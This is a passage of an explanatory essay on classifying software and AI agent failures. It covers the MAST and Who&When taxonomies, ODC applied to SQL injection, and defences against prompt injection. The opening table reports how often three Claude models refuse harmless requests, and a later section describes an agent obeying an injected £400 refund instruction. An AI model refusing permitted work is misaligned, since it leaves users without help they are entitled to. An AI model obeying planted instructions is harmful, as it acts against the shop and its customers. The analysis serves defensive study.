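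| Model | Refusing harmless requests | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring needs such as distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% |

These figures show how easily the search found failures, not how often users would encounter them, and the categories describe behaviour rather than fixes. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that two models will have similar profiles, even when both come from the same company.

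A baseline from earlier versions of one product may not stay valid either. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training and often many small adjustments. A company that changes its rewards and data with every update might collect 50 results, each from a different process.

### A verdict on each premise

| Premise | Verdict for trained models |
|---|---|
| The correction shows what the defect was | False in general. It shows where the team chose to intervene, and very different interventions can stop the same failure |
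| Each defect has one type | False for flaws in a mixture of data or rewards. More plausible for wrong labels, although developers can remove them or correct them |
| Each type points to few stages | Unsupported as a rule, because later training or a system prompt can offset a flaw from an earlier stage. Checkpoints and retraining can locate the stage in some cases |
| The fix removes the defect | Unsafe to assume. Developers need to test other contexts, including ones that resemble the faulty training data, and check for new failures |
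| The normal mix of types is similar between products | Untested for types of correction. The large differences between related models give little reason to expect it |

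## How close do failure categories for language-model agents come to measurement?

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a database, over many steps. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles also send each other messages. The software saves every message, command and result in order, and researchers call this record a trace.

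An agent's trace gives an analyst more to classify than a single answer does. If an agent misstates the price of a shirt, the trace shows whether it looked the price up, what the database returned and what the agent wrote next, none of which an analyst could tell from the answer alone. The drawback is that traces can be long, and those collected for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) averaged over 15,000 lines.

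### Fourteen failure modes

Cemri and colleagues derived MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three categories, from traces of five multi-agent systems. Annotators read more than 150 traces, labeled each thing that went wrong, and compared new labels with old ones until they learned nothing new from further traces. This took each annotator over 20 hours.

| Category | Failure modes | Share of failures |
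|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not recognising when to stop | 41.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own stated reasoning | 36.9% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, checking incorrectly | 21.3% |

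For each run, the annotator answers yes or no for each of the 14 failure modes, so one run can have several modes, whereas ODC allows only one value per defect. Each mode's share is its fraction of all the yes answers, so a run with five yeses counts five times as much as a run with one.

Three annotators tested the first version of the list on five traces, with a kappa of 0.24. They then redefined, split, merged and dropped modes until they agreed on those traces. On five new traces their kappa was 0.92, and on five more it was 0.84. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 matches the average of these two rounds.

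Using new traces was good practice, because people can always reach agreement on cases they have already discussed. But the annotators had just rewritten the definitions themselves and had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements. They may have settled many borderline cases in ways that the written definitions don't record. Cemri and colleagues later reached an agreement score of 0.79 on two systems they had not used to build the list, without changing the list again. That is better evidence that the modes apply to other systems, but they present it as a test on new systems, not with new annotators.

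The released human-labelled data cover only 19 runs. The list had 18 modes in the first round, 17 in the next two and 14 in the last, so the two highest kappas were apparently measured on a longer list than the published one.

### A program that labels the other runs

Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some examples, then compared its labels with the annotators' third-round labels. The model's accuracy was 94% and its kappa was 0.77. Without the examples, its kappa was 0.58.

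That round had five traces. The published scores exactly match what 85 yes-or-no decisions (17 modes for each trace) would give if the annotators answered yes 13 times and the program found ten of those failures and answered yes in two other cases. In that case, a program that always answered no would have been right 85% of the time. Ten out of 13 is also compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 50% to 92%.

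The program then labeled the rest of the collection, which has since grown to 1,642 runs. Therefore, most of the evidence on how common each mode is depends on a check of the program against about a dozen failures.

### One refund in three categories

Suppose the online shop uses three agents to handle returns. A customer has sent back two shirts.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Planner | Asks the order agent for the price of the two shirts |
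| 1 | Order agent | Looks up the order, which shows a list price of £20 per shirt and a discount that reduced it to £16 |
| 2 | Order agent | Replies that the shirts cost £20 each |
| 3 | Planner | Notes that the shop refunds only what a customer paid, then proposes £40 without asking about discounts |
| 4 | Checker | Confirms that 2 × £20 is £40 and approves the refund |
| 5 | Planner | Pays the customer £40, which is £8 too much |

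Under MAST, an annotator would probably mark withheld information at step 2, failure to ask for clarification at step 3 and incomplete verification at step 4. The last one may not count, because Cemri and colleagues say that when a checker misses an earlier error, the failure belongs to its origin and is not merely a verification failure. One annotator could therefore mark both the origin and the verification failure, while another could mark only the origin.

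The choice matters more if each run gets only one category. An analyst who classifies by symptom sees that the checker approved a wrong payment and assigns the run to task verification. A manager would then improve the checker.

An analyst who classifies failures by the decisive step looks for the first mistake whose correction would have saved the run. That seems to be step 2, where the order agent left out the discount, so the category is inter-agent misalignment. But the run would also have succeeded if the planner had asked at step 0 for what the customer paid instead of the price. If asking for the price was a mistake, the decisive step is the planner's step 0.

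Finally, the analyst could wait for the repair, as in ODC. Suppose the developers rewrite the order agent's instructions so that it always reports the amount paid. That repair suggests a specification issue, which Cemri and colleagues define to include poor or ambiguous instructions. However, none of the category's five modes describes a poor instruction, because they all describe what an agent did. If the developers had instead made the checker compare refunds with payments, the repair would have pointed to verification.

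MAST has a stated procedure for recognising each mode, but it needs a clearer rule for cases where one error leads to another. ODC's rule of classifying a defect by its repair wouldn't provide one, because several repairs would work in such cases, as they often do for trained models.

### Which agent, and at which step?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, leave out categories of failure and try to locate the error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

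Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with the mistake at t corrected) = 0

where the steps before t stay the same and later steps follow from the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled all of these systems except Magentic-One, a team of agents designed by hand. Three experts divided the runs among themselves and named the responsible agent and step for each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, discussed those until they agreed, and then reviewed one another's work. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run, compared with at most four minutes per defect in ODC.

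The definition is precise, but the experts' instructions depart from it. They were told to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake and to "allow for some subjectivity". In the refund example, an expert who thinks approving a wrong payment is the most serious mistake would name the checker, but the order agent is the one that fits the definition. Zhang and colleagues also report no agreement figure corrected for chance. The experts' final consensus shows that they could persuade each other, which is a lower standard than reaching the same answer separately.

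Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could reach the same answers as the experts. These are the results when it was also given the correct solution to the task.

| What GPT-4o had to find | Method | Algorithm-assembled systems | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible agent | Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| Responsible agent | Read the whole trace at once | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Decisive step | Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
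| Decisive step | Read the whole trace at once | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Decisive step | Judge one step at a time | 25.5% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o named the right agent about half the time. When it read the shorter traces whole, it did worse than chance at finding the step. Accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero for the longest traces.

Models newer than GPT-4o still disagree about where runs go wrong. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the step at which each of 1,496 failed runs went wrong. All three agreed on 766 runs (51%), and 384 (26%) went to manual review because there was no majority. People agreed more often in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where three annotators working separately all chose the same point of failure in 396 of 536 cases (74%). The two papers used different runs, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but 74% is encouraging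 for a choice with so many possible answers.

Methods that are often wrong about individual failures can still produce useful counts. In Magentic-One, all the methods run with GPT-4o correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods work better for statistics than for single runs. ODC relies on the same assumption, but one correct ranking is an easy test, because a method that simply blamed whichever agent had the most to do might also pass.

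A developer can check by experiment whether a step is decisive. They can correct step 2, restart the agents from there and see whether the refund comes out right. One success proves little, though, because agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose the shop's agents get the refund right in 8 of 20 restarts from step 2 without a correction, because the order agent sometimes mentions the discount. If correcting the step raises this to 18 of 20, the step clearly mattered. Running 20 restarts with a correction and 20 without for each of the six steps takes 240 restarts, which is tedious but usually far cheaper than retraining a model. The experts who labelled Who&When instead judged the effect of a correction by reading the trace.

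### Agreement between people who did not write the list

Several newer studies show how much agreement depends on who labels the runs and what they see first.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) presents a taxonomy drawn from published papers and from failures reported on GitHub. Initial agreement was low, mainly because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the detailed failure types. Agreement between a person and a language model later reached 0.72 for the papers and 0.81 for GitHub, but the paper treats these figures as secondary. To check agreement between people, a second annotator practised on separate cases and then labelled 280 items without seeing any earlier labels. This is the right way to test whether the taxonomy works for someone who must rely on its definitions.

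Other study designs make it easier for annotators to agree. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for 1,794 runs of coding agents, and two people reviewed each draft against the full trace. The reviewers can agree and both be wrong if they accept the same plausible mistake in the draft. In *Sentry* (2026), two people separately applied only three broad labels: the agent attempted an action that the environment can't execute, it made no progress, or its reasoning did not match what it had observed. Broad labels are easier to apply, but they would not help the shop's developers choose between rewriting an instruction and adding a check.

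*AlphaDiana* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with two people on 17 error codes. The model agreed with them on 88% of decisions, about as often as they agreed with each other. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is much lower because most codes are absent from most runs. The study started with 60 runs recorded as failures but kept only 42 after checking whether each task was valid and how the run had actually ended. This suggests that recorded failures should be checked before their causes are classified.

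Two language models can also disagree with each other. *BenchTrace* (2026) compares labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only failures that both models found in roughly the same place. Even for these failures, their agreement on the failure mode varies widely between tasks.

| Study | Who labelled what | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, first round | Three people, before they revised the list | 0.24 |
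| Cemri and colleagues, later rounds | The same people, on new traces | 0.92 and 0.84 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | First attempts with detailed types | About 0.3 to 0.4 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Three people, on the least reliable of four categories | 0.37 |
| *AlphaDiana* | A language model and each of two people, 17 codes | 0.54 |
| *BenchTrace* | Two language models, six kinds of task | 0.23 to 0.64 |
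| *Sentry* | Two people, three broad labels | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| *Failure as a Process* | Two people who reviewed the same drafts | 0.78 to 0.94 |

The highest figures come from people who had refined the list together, used very few labels or started from a shared draft. One would expect this pattern, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that these conditions explain it. The least reliable category in *Repair or Resample?* concerns repeated or stalled progress. This can be hard to judge from a trace because an agent that tries the same search twice may be stuck or may be sensibly checking whether a page has loaded.

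Some researchers use no human labellers. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude labelled 96 traces, many of them from Who&When. All the records passed an automatic format check, which did not test whether the labels were right. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of them.

### Acting on the categories

Cemri and colleagues went further than most by changing a system in response to its failures. ChatDev is a team of agents that imitates a software company. The agents that reviewed its programs often checked only superficial things, such as whether the code compiled, and they approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves. Rewriting the agents' role descriptions raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check that the program met the aims of the task raised it by 15.6 percentage points. ChatDev had solved at most a third of the problems before these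 changes, so it still failed on more than half.

Both comparisons kept the underlying model and the user's request the same, so they are better controlled than most of the evidence for ODC. They show that the system's design was part of the problem, but they are weaker evidence that the categories identified the right part of the design, because a good final check catches errors wherever they start. In the refund example, a better checker would have saved the £8 even though the error began with the order agent. A test of the categories would compare a change based on them with an equally laborious change aimed at a less common failure.

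The same paper includes a smaller, more direct test. When asked for a standard Wordle game with a daily word, ChatDev wrote one with a short fixed list of words. To check whether the request had been too vague, the researchers asked explicitly for a new random word each day and no fixed list. ChatDev used a fixed list again, so vagueness did not explain the failure.

Failure categories can also be checked against successful runs. Repeating steps is the most common mode in MAST, but if agents repeat steps just as often when they succeed, stopping them might save time without preventing failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used a model to label 500 successful runs for comparison with failed ones, without telling it how the runs had ended. It also had three people describe what went wrong in 200 failed runs before they saw the taxonomy. Both precautions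 would improve other studies of this kind.

MAST therefore partly meets the third requirement for an operational category. Developers can use its counts to find changes they can try within days, but a rise in the success rate doesn't by itself confirm the diagnosis.

### Do the shares stay the same?

A manager can use a baseline only if the normal mix of failures lasts long enough to be useful, and the mix changes from one agent design to another. In the runs that Cemri and colleagues studied, ignoring another agent's input was the rarest failure mode, at 0.17% of failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the same 14 modes to more than 1,600 failed runs of systems in which an agent can consult a stronger model, and ignoring input is one of the two dominant errors in those runs. This makes sense, since an agent that receives more advice has more chances to ignore it. The share also depends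 on the task, as ignored advice was common on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, but much less common on another benchmark, τ²-bench.

Some agent designs rule out certain failure modes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams whose agents work for different people and keep their information private. According to its comparison with MAST, repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations don't arise as failures of such teams, because they require a shared process. These three modes made up 22.8% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted, so a company that moved to this design would need a new baseline even if it kept the same model.

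The share of failures in each category can differ even within one paper. A diagram of the method in the paper by Cemri and colleagues gives the three categories shares of about 37%, 31% and 31%, while the final results put task verification at only 21%. The diagram may show an earlier count, but a ten-point difference could change which weakness a developer tackles first.

There is less evidence about changing only the model, because most of these studies also differ in their tasks, designs and annotators. Murray and colleagues found large differences between three Claude models, which is a reason to expect instability. Better models also fail on different tasks. If a new model stops repeating steps on easy tasks, bad checks can make up a larger share of its failures even if the number of bad checks falls. Shares of software defects can mislead in the same way.

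A team can avoid this confusion by running both models on the same tasks, in the same design, with the same annotator, and counting failures per 100 attempts. If the annotator is a language model, the team will probably replace it within months too, which can also shift the shares. Saved traces have an advantage over ordinary defect records here, because the team can have the new annotator relabel the old runs and see how much of the change comes from the annotator.

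## Can a fixed set of categories show that a failure is of a new kind?

A team can relabel old traces to find out whether a familiar kind of failure has become more common. It may also need to know whether a failure is new, because a new kind may call for new tests or a new defence. Security engineers have long dealt with this problem, and their best-known example is an attack on ordinary web forms.

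### An old repair for a new attack

The online shop has a page where customers look up an order by its number. The program inserts whatever the customer types into a command in SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. If someone types a fragment of SQL instead of a number, the database treats it as part of the programmer's command and runs it, which may return other customers' passwords. Security engineers call this SQL injection. According to *Evaluating the [In]security of Web Applications*, it dates from the 1990s but became widely known only around 2004, long after eBay and Amazon had launched their sites.

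A calendar add-on for PHP-Fusion, a program for building websites, had an SQL injection flaw in a field that should have held a number. Its developers fixed it by adding one line that replaces anything other than a number with −1. Under the 1992 definitions, the flaw is a checking defect with the qualifier "missing", just like the shop's failure to reject an order for minus three shirts. ODC's designers added types when programmers began making repairs that the list lacked. Checking input was not a new kind of repair, so by that rule SQL injection needed no new type.

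There is a good case, though, for calling the trigger new. Chillarege and colleagues noted that defects of one type may need different triggers to surface. A checking defect, for example, might stay hidden until the system is recovering from a failure or running on new hardware. An order for minus three shirts is a boundary condition that a customer could enter by mistake, but nobody accidentally types working SQL into an order form. A tester could record the SQL trigger as "variation", although varying the input by trying 0, −1 and a very large number would not have exposed the flaw.

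The best defence was also different. A numeric check doesn't work in a field where customers may type any text, such as a delivery note. Programmers can instead use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as part of the command. A programmer who fixed the order page this way might record an interface defect, because the repair changes how one component passes a value to another. That type would differ from the calendar defect's type but would still be on the 1992 list.

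### What 655 security fixes had in common

In *Mapping software faults with web security vulnerabilities*, Fonseca and Vieira (2008) analysed 655 security patches from six widely used web applications. They classified each fix with the refined ODC types that Durães and Madeira had developed for planting faults, and compared the patches with studies of ordinary faults. The patches fixed SQL injection and cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in a visitor's browser.

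Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues later reported the results in detail in *Field Studies on Resilience*. One fault type accounted for 497 of the 655 fixes, or 76%. In these fixes, the programmer added a call to a function that cleans or converts the input, and the program then used the result. Among 668 ordinary faults in twelve programs, the most common detailed type accounted for only 10%. Part of this difference comes from the choice of sample, since SQL injection and XSS both exploit input that a program has failed to clean. One application, PHP-Nuke, also supplied 45% of the fixes, but without it the most common type still accounts for 68%.

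The researchers had to add this type because of a gap in their list, not because the attack was new. The existing type for a missing function call covered only calls whose result the program ignores, and the new one covers calls whose result it uses. Durães and Madeira had classified the existing type under algorithm. The 1992 definition of checking seems to fit a cleaning function at least as well, since it covers failures to validate data before use. Either way, the fixes belong to an old ODC type.

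All six applications were written in PHP, which lets the same variable hold a number or text. In *Analysis of Field Data on Web Security Vulnerabilities* (2014), Fonseca, Seixas and colleagues added 60 fixes from eleven applications written in languages with stricter rules about what a variable can hold.

| Applications | SQL injection fixes that added a cleaning function | XSS fixes that added a cleaning function |
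|---|---|---|
| Six in PHP | 140 of 193 (73%) | 357 of 462 (77%) |
| Eleven in Java, C# or Visual Basic | 4 of 19 (21%) | 34 of 41 (83%) |

In PHP, the two attacks were almost indistinguishable by fault type alone. In the stricter languages, the repairs differed considerably, although 19 SQL injection fixes are too few for a precise estimate. Strict rules already stop a program from storing text in a numeric variable, and Fonseca and colleagues found that about half of the PHP vulnerabilities came from a missing conversion to a number. So whether two attacks look like one kind of defect can depend on the language of the attacked programs.

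### New compared with what?

This suggests that whether a failure is a new class or a new instance of an old one depends on which attribute is compared and for what purpose. If the shop wants to train programmers, it can compare repairs, and SQL injection is an instance of an old class because the repair is to validate input. If it wants to plan tests, it should compare triggers, and SQL injection is a new class because testers now have to imitate an attacker. If it wants to choose a defence, it should ask which protections would stop the attack, and by that measure SQL injection is also a new class.

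One could object that this makes classification too much a matter of taste, because some groupings allow better predictions than others. Doctors who sort infections by microbe can predict how an illness will spread and develop, and which drugs will work. A class that supports so many predictions seems to be a fact about the world, whatever anyone wants to use it for.

The objection is right that groupings aren't all equally good just because they depend on a purpose. Once the shop has chosen what to predict, evidence can show that one grouping predicts it better than another. For example, one could group SQL injection and XSS as cases in which a program treats data as instructions. Anyone who formed this class from SQL injection alone could have predicted that web browsers would be vulnerable too, because they run scripts embedded in pages.

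But a grouping that predicts one thing well may predict another badly. The class "data treated as instructions" covers both SQL injection and cross-site scripting (XSS), but it doesn't show what the attacker gains. SQL injection typically exposes the contents of the database, while XSS typically gives control of a visitor's session. The Open Web Application Security Project, a non-profit group, listed injection and XSS separately in its 2010 ranking of risks, although both fit the broader class. When one grouping predicts the repair, the trigger, the defence and the harm, people can reasonably talk about "a new kind of failure" without naming an attribute. SQL injection isn't such a case, because different attributes group it differently.

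### A list of repairs is not a list of attacks

If the kinds of repair are limited, as Chillarege and colleagues argued, a short list could plausibly cover them. That doesn't mean the list also covers the kinds of attack.

*Evaluating the [In]security of Web Applications* reproduces a classification by Halfond and colleagues that divides SQL injection into seven techniques. An attacker can, for example, make a condition always true to get past a login, attach a second query to the first, work out hidden data from a series of yes-or-no responses, or disguise the injected text so that filters don't recognise it. One parameterised query on the shop's order page could block most of these techniques at once, but the defect record would show a single repair, and nobody could reconstruct the seven techniques from it.

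An attacker can also submit text that the program stores harmlessly and later uses in a database command. A programmer who checks everything that arrives through web forms but trusts the shop's own database would miss this. The fix would again be to add a missing check, even though the attack took a different route.

Fonseca and colleagues found direct evidence of attacks changing while the type of repair stayed the same. Some applications used a search pattern to filter out suspicious input, and their developers often adjusted it slightly as new attacks appeared. Each change corrected a wrong value, so an analyst would have recorded the same few fault types every time. From a count of those types, the analyst would get a useful warning that the filter kept needing repairs, but could not tell that attackers had found a new way through.

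### When an attacker chooses the trigger

ODC's counts describe the defects that testers and users happened to expose. The counts are often a reasonable guide to future ordinary failures, because next month's customers will probably behave much like this month's. They are a less reliable guide to failures caused by attackers, who have no reason to behave like testers or customers.

Suppose the shop takes 100,000 orders a month and has two flaws. Ordinary customers trigger the first once in 1,000 orders, or about 100 times a month, and the second once in ten million orders, or about once every eight years. A manager who looks at the failure counts would sensibly fix the first and might never hear of the second. But an attacker who knows about the second flaw can trigger it with every request, so its frequency in ordinary use is almost no guide to how often it will do damage.

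The figures fit this reasoning, though they come from different sources with different methods. A 2007 count cited in *Evaluating the [In]security of Web Applications* put SQL injection at 13.6% of publicly reported web vulnerabilities. A 2007 report put its share of exploited vulnerabilities at 50%, and a 2009 report put it at 40%. Fonseca and colleagues found more than twice as many fixes for XSS as for SQL injection, but published attack code for SQL injection grew faster. They suggest that attackers prefer SQL injection because databases hold valuable information, such as credit card numbers. Their 121 published attacks came from one website, so the sample leaves out attacks that criminals kept to themselves.

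The distribution also depends on how defenders search. Williams (2020) compared four techniques for finding vulnerabilities in health-record software and reported that no single technique found every type. Very few individual vulnerabilities were found by more than one technique. In one product, automated attacks found 71 vulnerabilities per hour, while a person exploring freely found 0.4. If a company switched from one of these techniques to the other, the mix of vulnerabilities it recorded could change completely without any change to the product.

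A defender of ODC can reply that triggers are still useful here because a missing one can show people where to look, as it did when IBM repeated a design review. The shop could compare the triggers its testers use with those in published attacks, much as ODC compares test triggers with field triggers from customers. If half of the published attacks on similar sites use stored text and the shop's testers have never found a defect that way, they have probably not tried hard enough. Fonseca and colleagues propose a related use for their data, planting realistic vulnerabilities in a program to see whether inspectors and security tools find them.

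This reply works for triggers that someone has already listed. But a tester in the early 1990s had no entry for SQL injection, so they could not have noticed that its count was zero. Attackers also adapt, unlike workloads and hardware. If the shop closes one gap, attackers who fail there will try elsewhere, so the shop has to repeat the comparison with recent attacks.

### What would repair a prompt injection?

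Prompt injection raises the same question about language models. Suppose the shop's returns agent reads a customer's complaint that includes an instruction to refund £400 for a £16 shirt, and the agent issues the refund.

Classified by trigger, prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection, since an outsider has put an instruction where the system expected data. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that two years earlier Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had said prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future". By December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the agency was warning against treating the two alike.

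ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) explains the agency's reason. Protection against SQL injection relies on separating data from instructions, but a language model receives both as one sequence of text, and nothing inside it enforces the separation. Prompt injection therefore has a familiar trigger but needs a new defence, almost the reverse of SQL injection, which had a new trigger but a familiar repair. The agency's earlier comparison could help a tester think of attacks to try, but a designer who relied on it might wrongly expect a complete fix.

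The shop could stop this failure in at least three ways, so it is hard to say which would count as the repair. The same is true of other model failures that have several remedies.

- It could filter out complaints that contain suspicious phrases. Customers could reword the instruction or write it in another language, so the developers would probably have to keep updating the filter, as the PHP developers did.
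- It could train the model to ignore such instructions. But one of the remedies in the study by Chen and colleagues worked only on the test it was optimised against, so success on one set of attacks is no guarantee for the variants.
- It could add ordinary code that rejects any refund larger than the customer's payment. This covers every possible wording, because the code never reads the complaint.

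The NCSC favours safeguards like the last one, which limit what a system can do instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. But this limit prevents only one consequence, and the model remains just as easy to mislead. A complaint could still get the agent to refund £16 for a shirt the customer never returned, or to reveal another customer's address if it has access to one. Each of these would need its own safeguard.

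ODC would classify the refund limit as a checking defect with the qualifier "missing". That describes the code accurately, but the record would look just like the one for minus three shirts. To find out whether the shop faced a new kind of failure, an analyst would also have to record the trigger and whether the repair had changed the model or only restricted it.

### What a complete record would show

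If a company has categorized and repaired every failure it recorded, it has shown that its list of categories was adequate for the failures it found. If people could have answered "none of these" and never did, the company can also estimate how many similar failures in the near future won't fit the list. By a common rule of thumb, when n cases in a row fit, the true share of misfits is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 cases, that limit is about 1%.

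This works only if the company kept the cases that were hard to classify. The researchers who studied the PHP applications set aside 5.4% of the fixes because they were too complex to classify. Some of these fixes created new functions or changed the structure of the code. The scheme used only four ODC types (assignment, checking, interface and algorithm), so at least some of the discarded fixes may have been for function defects. The four types fitted all the remaining fixes partly because the researchers had removed the ones most likely to need another type.

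Even an honest list with no misfits shows nothing about how many failures remain undiscovered. One way to estimate that number is to have two teams search separately. If one finds a vulnerabilities, the other finds b, and c are the same, the estimated total is

N = ab / c

Suppose one team finds 50 vulnerabilities and the other finds 40. If 20 are the same, the teams have found 70 between them, and the estimated total is about 100, so about 30 remain. If only two are the same, the estimated total is about 1,000 and more than 900 remain. Every vulnerability might fit the list in both cases. The formula assumes that all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find and that finding one by one method doesn't affect the chance of finding it by the other. The small overlap that Williams reported could therefore mean that many vulnerabilities remained, or only that the two techniques find different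 kinds of vulnerability.

A company also can't assume that undiscovered failures resemble the known ones. In *FaultMiner*, Gopalakrishna, Spafford and Vitek (2006) point out that methods for detecting vulnerabilities generally rely on knowing a defect's signature in advance, such as a call to a function considered unsafe. If the company builds one automatic test for each category on its list, every test can pass while a failure with an unknown signature goes unnoticed. To look for such failures, it needs people who are free to ignore the list, including some who try to break the system in ways no customer would.
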